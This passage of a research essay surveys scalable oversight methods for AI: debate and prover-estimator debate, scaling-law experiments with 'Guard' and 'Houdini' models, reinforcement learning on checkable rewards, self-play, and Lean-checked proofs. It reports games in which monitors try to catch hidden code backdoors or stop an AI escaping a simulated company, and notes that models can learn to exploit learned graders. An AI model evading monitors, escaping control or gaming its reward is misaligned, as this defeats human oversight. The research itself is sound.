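The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For the primes up to a trillion, the debate would take about 40 rounds instead of four, because each round halves the range.

The theorem assumes optimal play, which no real program provides. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. A game between strong players is evidence about a move, but not proof. For example, if two copies of KataGo debated whether a ring of stones was safe, both would probably miss the danger, and the final score would support the wrong answer.

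Irving and colleagues also tried a debate about images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network given only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified 59.4% of the images correctly. In the debate, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels chosen by tree search. The honest player beat every possible lie on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

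The liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its claim as the players revealed pixels, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so the result depended heavily on that rule. The experiment is also an easy case for debate, because the judge lacked information rather than ability, and neither player could lie about a pixel.

Irving and colleagues also note that human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a judge might be able to follow any three statements of a long debate but not the whole. A novice can judge a game of Go piece by piece, by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end, but nobody knows how well this approach works for arguments in words.

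### Can a system explain what it knows by intuition?

A harder case is a system that has learned to recognise good answers but cannot break its judgement into steps. AlphaGo Zero's network does something like this when it outputs a strong move without any search. Hubinger's worry about flashes of insight applies here, because even with unlimited training, amplification only approaches what a huge tree of people consulting one another could do.

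Some of AlphaGo Zero's intuition came from explicit steps. Its network learned which moves to suggest by imitating searches of 1,600 simulations. Most of those simulations used the judgement of an earlier version of the network, which had also learned from searches. Expanding one judgement into the search behind it gives about 1,600 more judgements. A second round of expansion gives about 2.56 million, and a third gives about 4 billion. That is far too many steps for a person to read. Debate is designed for this situation, since it follows only the disputed line.

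The network learned to estimate the value of a position by predicting the results of millions of finished games. It may rate a position highly because similar positions usually led to wins. This is a generalisation from experience, like a doctor's sense that a patient looks ill, and there may be no chain of reasoning behind it to recover.

A game of Go can serve as a debate even if both players choose every move by intuition and explain none of them, because the final score decides the winner. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a counterexample to the idea that an overseer must understand each move. It is also a good model for oversight wherever two systems can continue a disagreement until it reaches an outcome that a person can judge.

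Many disagreements, unlike a game of Go, have no final result that shows who is right. Two systems debating an economic policy cannot run the economy forward to check. They might narrow the dispute to whether households will save more than they did in the last recession, and one system might be right about this only because it has learned patterns from a vast amount of data. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments may depend on concepts the judge cannot understand, or on kinds of reasoning people have not yet developed.

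Part of their reply is that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, even from stronger systems. This is a reasonable rule for dangerous decisions, but applying it everywhere would mean rejecting AlphaFold's predictions, which biologists trust because of its record in experiments.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the system has a sound reason for its answer, because a dishonest opponent can replace a simple question with unanswerable ones. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

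In their example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. She divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't find the factors. He therefore knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which. Finding out would mean factoring the number, which is so hard that the widely used RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do it.

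When Bob picks a range, Alice splits it again and makes the same claim about each part. If each round has ten subclaims, one of them false, and Bob guesses for six rounds, he has one chance in a million of ending at the error. In the debate about counting primes, he could work out the correct count for every range, so he always knew which range contained the error. The difficulty of finding the false subclaim doesn't arise in the PSPACE theorem, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

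The judge cannot solve the problem by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say that about a correct argument too. Another option is to make Alice write out a complete argument in steps that a person can judge. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater can then win efficiently, but this gives up debate's main advantage, that nobody has to produce the full argument.

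### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
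3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats, until a person can judge the claim directly.

Alice gains when Bob's next estimates, or the person's final judgement, show that Bob was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses when he was wrong in the other direction. She also receives an initial reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

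Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1. Her expected gain is

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that it is too high. Bob can give each of the ten parts a high probability and her overall claim a low one without contradicting himself, because he can also say that one of the parts is certainly false, so hiding the flaw has not helped her.

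The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim correctly can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, whatever Bob does, on nearly all questions. For any strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

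where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. If $\eta$ is small enough, an Alice who is right about only 60% of questions gets little more than 60% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest one. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but he never has to solve a problem like factoring.

The guarantee for honest answers requires *stability*, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

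An argument in which every step has to hold is much less stable. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two can be wrong together, the argument is certain to contain an error, so $\rho$ is 100. A sharp win in chess has the same structure, because one overlooked reply refutes it. Prover-estimator debate might therefore reject a correct claim about one of AlphaZero's tactical moves, while ordinary debate could settle it by playing out the moves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a program like Lean can check, and using prover-estimator debate for less precise claims.

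Low values of $\rho$ also make training practical. With ten subclaims per round, six rounds and Bob choosing at random, an ordinary debate would expose a hidden flaw about once in a million attempts. In prover-estimator debate, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds, which gives 64 if $\rho$ is 2. But Bob's computation grows by a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. So Alice could not simply list 250 possible replies to a Go move and ask for probabilities.

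An unstable argument only makes the method less useful, because the limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff does not depend on stability. The same is true if Alice knows an answer by intuition but cannot answer the subclaims that would support it. The method then rejects a correct answer instead of accepting a false one. So it protects an overseer from bad arguments, but does not produce good arguments for what Alice knows by intuition.

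The result is still entirely theoretical. It concerns average payoffs over many questions, so a judge could be wrong about a particular one, and it assumes the person's final judgements are correct. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. According to the July 2026 revision, three of its six authors found and corrected the error.

### How much weaker can an overseer be?

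Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap between two language models grows. They had models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or detect a "Houdini", and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

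They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer.

The approach was first tested on a simple relative of nim. Players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who stops at 16 can always win, because the opponent must stop between 17 and 20, which leaves 21 within reach. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 safe places to stop. Weak models did badly whatever their ability, stronger ones improved steadily, and improvement stopped once models had found the perfect strategy. In a game like this, a weaker overseer can come to play as well as a stronger opponent. The four games meant to represent oversight were harder, and the table gives the projected success rates when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

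| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge picks the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | an auditor spots harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | a monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but 51.7% is hardly better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, better judges did better, but better debaters had no more success against them. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' skill to make no difference, since each debate has a debater on both sides.

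In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often as attackers, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones. This may not hold for real software, because the programs were short and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

The projected rates assume that developers use several stages of oversight where this helps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in skill at the game, and that skill rises point for point with ability. A single stage succeeds about 15% of the time. With two stages, the difference in skill at each is only 50 points, so each succeeds about 43% of the time and both succeed about 18% of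 the time. With three stages, the overall success rate falls to about 16%, so adding stages eventually lowers the chance of success.

These numbers are better for comparing designs than for predicting how well oversight of a superhuman system would work. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive instead of training them to, tested only single stages, and calculated the multi-stage results from fitted lines. They also treated the stages as independent. If each model passed its blind spots on to the next, as KataGo did when it trained on its own games, a mistake that got through one stage would probably get through the others.

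## Does reinforcement learning give language models skills their pretraining lacked?

The argument against both oversight methods assumes that future general systems may become competent the way AlphaZero did. Today's most general systems are language models, and developers now train many of them partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This resembles AlphaZero's training, except that a language model starts from pretraining on human text rather than from random weights.

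If reinforcement learning only makes a language model more reliable at things it could already do, then the model learned its skills from the same human text as the words and concepts people use to describe them. The elicitation assumption would therefore be safer for that model than for AlphaZero. But if reinforcement learning adds skills that pretraining did not supply, general systems could become more like AlphaZero as developers do more of it.

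### Training on answers that a program can check

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known answer, and checks code by running it on test cases.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example. DeepSeek started from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). People therefore gave the model no demonstrations of reasoning after pretraining, though its pretraining text presumably contained many.

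R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to train a network to grade the reasoning, because they had found that a model can learn to exploit such a grader during long training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose over training, and its answers grew longer.

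The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a relative of the method that trained the Generals.io agent. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

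If all eight attempts fail, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would get a useful signal from only about one group of eight in 1,250. AlphaGo Zero did not have this difficulty, since even random games of Go have a winner. A language model with random weights would almost never write a correct proof or a working program. It therefore needs pretraining to get its first successes, and the dispute is about how far reinforcement learning can then extend its abilities.

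### A test that counts any success

To find out whether a skill is new, researchers give the model from before the training, called the *base model*, many attempts at each problem. The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Making exactly $k$ attempts would give a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

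$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and gets 2 right. There are $\binom{10}{3}=120$ ways to choose three attempts, and $\binom{8}{3}=56$ of them contain only failures. So pass@3 is $1-56/120$, or about 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. Researchers then average pass@$k$ over all the problems in a test.

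A model can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, as this invented example with two problems shows.

| | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it can no longer solve B, which the base model would probably solve at least once in 128 attempts.

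### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

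The next table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as GRPO trained it on competition mathematics.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to find a solution within 256 attempts, even on the problems it trained on. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

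They conclude that this training does not produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They explain this by comparing language models with AlphaGo Zero. There are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, so a language model needs its pretraining to produce anything sensible. But pretraining also keeps the model close to what it already writes. Attempts that differ greatly from this are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar methods.

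By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. So the small model could learn new methods, but reinforcement learning in these experiments did not produce them.

A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It identified 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The researchers also restarted training that seemed to have levelled off and ran it for 2,000 more steps. Accuracy rose from 30% to 41% under a marking scheme that ignored formatting, which they regard as a modest gain in reasoning. However, higher accuracy doesn't show that the model can solve a wider range of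 problems, so the gain could still come from using existing skills more reliably.

### What the test can miss

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of finding the right one in that many attempts.

The researchers checked whether lucky guesses could explain the results. They read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. The researchers also removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and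 saw a similar trend on the remaining 18. Coding problems gave the same result, and passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses therefore probably inflate some of the scores, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

Another possible explanation is that training makes a model's answers less varied, so extra attempts repeat the same failure. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, the trained model did slightly better but still fell behind the base model.

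The paper's general conclusion is stronger than some of its figures support. In a comparison of six training algorithms, the scores at 256 attempts on new competition problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, while the base model scored 69.1%. On an easier set, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model. The trained models therefore roughly matched the base model in this comparison, and a clear decline appears only with further training.

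The test also can't prove that a skill is absent. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, its pass@1024 is about 0.1%, and most experiments would record zero. Even when the test does detect a skill, a correct solution that appears once in 500 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't recognise it. If reinforcement learning raised that chance to one in two, the change would count as sharpening under this test, though the user would see a new ability.

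The models may have trained for too short a time, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result. *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite *ProRL* as one of the main pieces of evidence against the sharpening view.

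### Can models learn to combine skills?

A new skill can be a combination of old ones. For example, a model might be able to reverse a word and to move each letter one place along the alphabet, but not to do one after the other, which would turn "cat" into "tac" and then "ubd". Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used string transformations of this general type in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They argue that language models learn genuinely new skills during reinforcement learning by composing the ones they have.

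Other experiments suggest that this happens only under certain conditions. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills, trained models on each skill separately, and then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but in almost all cases failed to combine them. Practicing the skills separately may therefore not be enough, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It also found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills.

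*Composition-RL* (2026) gave models this practice by joining two problems so that the answer to one became part of the other, then tested the models on chains of three.

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on joined problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gains are large, and the test chains were longer than those in training. But the scores are average accuracy over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models could have solved the same chains before this training if given hundreds of attempts.

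Models also need some initial success with combined tasks. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model had to predict the result of four string operations in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, its accuracy stayed below 3%. When the model first learned from examples of combined operations, it reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. With a restricted set of operations, accuracy was 48% after the examples and 61% after reinforcement learning. This is expected under GRPO's scoring rule, which provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails.

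*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning selected between methods that models had already learned but did not produce a new one. The researchers taught some models to solve problems in arithmetic modulo 11 by reasoning only forwards, and others by reasoning only backwards. After reinforcement learning, the forward models levelled off at about 60% on longer problems and the backward models at about 50%, and neither improved on the type of problem that did not suit their method. A model trained on both methods picked one at random at first, but it succeeded because reinforcement learning could select the better choice.

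Models do poorly when a problem needs an entirely different approach. The scores of OMEGA's models stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. The models in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, and could combine features they had learned separately, but their scores stayed near zero on unfamiliar types of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. The paper suggests that simulation features are easier to combine than mathematical skills because a program can join them as separate modules, whereas combining mathematical skills may require a new step in the reasoning.

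The way skills are combined also affects how hard the combination is to learn. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and build expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned expressions that split evenly into smaller parts before those that form one long chain of operations, and some long chains remained difficult.

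### Shortcuts that the original model almost never finds

If a model pretrained on much of the internet later learns to combine skills, its pretraining data may already have contained similar combinations. To rule this out, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language in which they could check every step.

The language has 20 letters, most or all of which can expand into one or more short strings. If b can expand into dff, for example, then dff can contract to b. The network was pretrained on long sequences of single expansions and contractions. It then had to reduce a long string to one letter, and earned a reward if its output had the right format and ended with the right letter. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between were valid.

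The network could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve most of the final test problems one contraction at a time. It could solve those only by combining contractions into one step, and its pretraining data contained no combined steps. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the network can replace bae with a in one step.

Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each problem (32,768 in total), so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single contractions by about step 12,500. The network reused many of the shortcuts it had found earlier, so it wasn't relying on a new lucky guess each time.

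Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which trains the network to imitate only successful attempts. The network improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it took many invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step, and the network learns to copy that step too. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it makes steps less likely if they are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. Checking outcomes was therefore enough here to favour sound steps, but it did not guarantee them.

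However, the network learned the shortcuts only if its pretraining had included runs of several contractions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues made such runs rarer but kept the total number of contractions the same, few shortcuts appeared. They conclude that pretraining supplies weak ingredients and reinforcement learning combines them into procedures.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify logical circuits. They gave the logical operations unfamiliar names and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. The model then solved 39 of 40 short problems, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 longer problems within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. It also learned to simplify "$X$ or ($Y$ exclusive-or $Y$)" to $X$, which is valid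 because "$Y$ exclusive-or $Y$" is always false. It applied this rule correctly in seven of nine circuits, though no example had demonstrated it and no training problem had required it.

This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen existing skills, because the researchers knew what the model had learned beforehand and checked each step. But the problems were hard because of the length limit. With more room, the original models might have solved many of them by applying the rules they already knew, one at a time. The new skill was doing in one step what used to take several, which falls short of AlphaZero's discovery of good play from the rules alone. This kind of skill is also convenient for decomposed oversight, because a person can check a shortcut by expanding it into the original steps.

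### Language models that set their own problems

Problems with known answers eventually run out or become too easy, whereas AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength. Researchers try to reproduce this in language models by having one copy of a model set problems for another. In *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), a model sets and solves its own coding tasks, with no starting tasks from people.

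The copy that sets the problems, called the conjecturer, must not be rewarded for trivial or impossible ones. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that most existing methods, including Absolute Zero, reward it only according to how often the solver succeeds. Such a reward can exclude problems that the solver always or never solves, but a problem can be moderately hard and still teach nothing useful. Bailey and colleagues argue that over long runs the conjecturer learns to produce needlessly complicated problems and progress stops.

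Their alternative, Self-Guided Self-Play, has three copies of a model work on 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean:

1. The conjecturer sees a statement that the solver has not yet proved, and writes an easier, related one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A third copy, the guide, scores the new statement for relevance and simplicity.

The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by the share of failed attempts, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in that round. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts and the guide gives the statement 6 points out of 8, the reward is $0.75\times6=4.5$. The guide could give zero points to a tangled statement that was just as hard, and the reward would then be zero.

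Without the guide, more than 80% of the new statements eventually took the form "this or that is true", often with several unrelated alternatives, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more problems to train on but made less progress. When the conjecturer was not given the unproved statements either, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. This version is the closest to Absolute Zero's design, though Bailey and colleagues did not test Absolute Zero itself. A conjecturer that never learned, as in AlphaProof, helped until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem it produced.

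Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of statements that the solver had proved at least once. The curve levels off at 67.1% for the full method, 65.5% without the guide, and about 60% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The guide's contribution of 1.6 points is small, given that the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. By this estimate, about a third of the statements would remain unproved however long the training ran, though some may be unprovable because of translation errors that the researchers missed.

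After 200 rounds, the solver, a model with 7 billion parameters, had proved more statements than a related model with 671 billion parameters could prove in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the solver, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and had trained on them. Repeated sampling from the small model without training is a better comparison, and it also did worse than self-play. Self-play therefore extended what the model could prove in practice on the statements it trained on.

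Both systems start from a pretrained language model. The "zero data" in Absolute Zero's subtitle refers to the tasks, not to the model's earlier training. Bailey and colleagues' model had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning on Lean proofs, and its target statements came mostly from problems written by people. They mention a 2024 system by Poesia and colleagues that comes closer to AlphaZero because it builds up mathematics from axioms alone.

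*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), lists objectives, initial data, tools, environments and safety limits among the things people still supply even when a model generates most of its own training. It also warns that models, problem-setters and graders may adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stays flat or falls.

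### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

These results could mean that pretraining limits everything a language model can later learn. Yang (2026) makes a related claim in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation that describes pretraining as the foundation of capability. Yang argues that today's models remain "fundamentally capped by their human creators", partly because they rely on a finite amount of human-generated data.

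The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning can take a model past the ceiling, if the ceiling is defined as the set of problems its base model can solve in a few hundred or a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues' models stayed mostly below it, but Abdulsalam and colleagues' models went above it, and Bailey and colleagues' self-play did better than repeated sampling from its starting model. The result probably depends on whether the training problems progress gradually from ones the model can solve to ones it can't. Abdulsalam and colleagues mixed easy problems with slightly harder ones, and self-play is designed to create such intermediate problems.

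Nearly all of these results fit the weaker claim that pretraining must supply the ingredients and some chance of early success. Under that claim, pretraining is a starting point that need not limit how far later training can go. AlphaZero's success rules out any general law that reinforcement learning can only sharpen what a network already knows, though it doesn't show that language models can go as far. Yang's dissertation reports that a model can improve its own pretraining by generating extra text from a fixed amount of human data, so the starting point may also get better.

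The elicitation assumption depends less on whether a skill is new than on whether the model can connect it to concepts that people use. A language model that discovers a shortcut in reinforcement learning still has the human concepts from its pretraining, which AlphaZero never had. Those concepts give a supervisor more ways to elicit the skill, provided that later training does not separate the skill from them. None of these studies tested whether later training does this.

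Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, or from even smaller networks on artificial tasks. The companies with the strongest models do not disclose enough about their training for others to repeat these comparisons, and outsiders generally can't give the base versions of those models a thousand attempts at a problem. Frontier developers may use far more reinforcement learning, on longer and more varied tasks, than any of these experiments did. The finding that short training mostly sharpens small models is fairly well supported, but it is a weak basis for predicting what much longer training does to large ones.

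## How far can a proof be trusted when only a machine has checked it?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Experts found the 166-page proof almost unreadable. AlphaZero's moves are also hard to follow, but the argument against the two oversight methods is about general systems, such as this model. Most mathematicians who have commented still believe the theorem, because a program called Lean accepted a proof of it.

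### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which also judged AlphaProof's attempts, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. This Lean theorem says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

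The first three lines give the statement that if $a$ is twice some number $m$ and $b$ is twice some number $n$, then $a+b$ is twice some number $k$. The last three lines give the proof, which takes $m$ and $n$ from the assumptions, sets $k$ to $m+n$, and uses a built-in procedure called `omega` for the arithmetic.

Lean expands these commands into a full chain of elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel also checks the inferences that `omega` supplies, so a fault in `omega` cannot make a false theorem pass. So it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a student or an AI system wrote the proof. An author could still cheat by adding an axiom or by using the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof, but Lean can list every axiom and `sorry` that a proof depends on.

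The kernel doesn't check whether the statement matches what its author meant. If the third line ended in `1 * k`, a proof could take $k$ to be $a+b$. Lean would accept it, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the crucial part of verification that people must still do is making sure that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove.

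People have to check the definitions too. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a hypothetical textbook that defines a number as the smallest $n$ for which $x+y=n$ has no solution in natural numbers. No such $n$ exists, since $x=n$ and $y=0$ is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function compiles without error, and Lean will then verify facts about a number that the textbook failed to define.

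Until recently, few research papers had Lean proofs because writing them took so long. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives $40\times20\times166=132{,}800$ hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model formalized it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but without it the estimate would still be 6,640 hours.

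### A fluid that breaks down in finite time

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure and $f$ is any outside force. The viscosity $\nu$ measures internal friction, which tends to smooth the motion. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements.

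| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unbounded | none | the flow always stays smooth |
| B | repeating in every direction | none | the flow always stays smooth |
| C | unbounded | smooth force allowed | the flow can break down |
| D | repeating in every direction | smooth force allowed | the flow can break down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the institute's problems. The company gave different statements to different groups of agents, which are copies of a model that work separately and send one another messages. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. People also steered the work by moving agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems, giving them a solution that about 100 agents had found to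 a related problem, and passing useful ideas between groups.

The agents had a proof after 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

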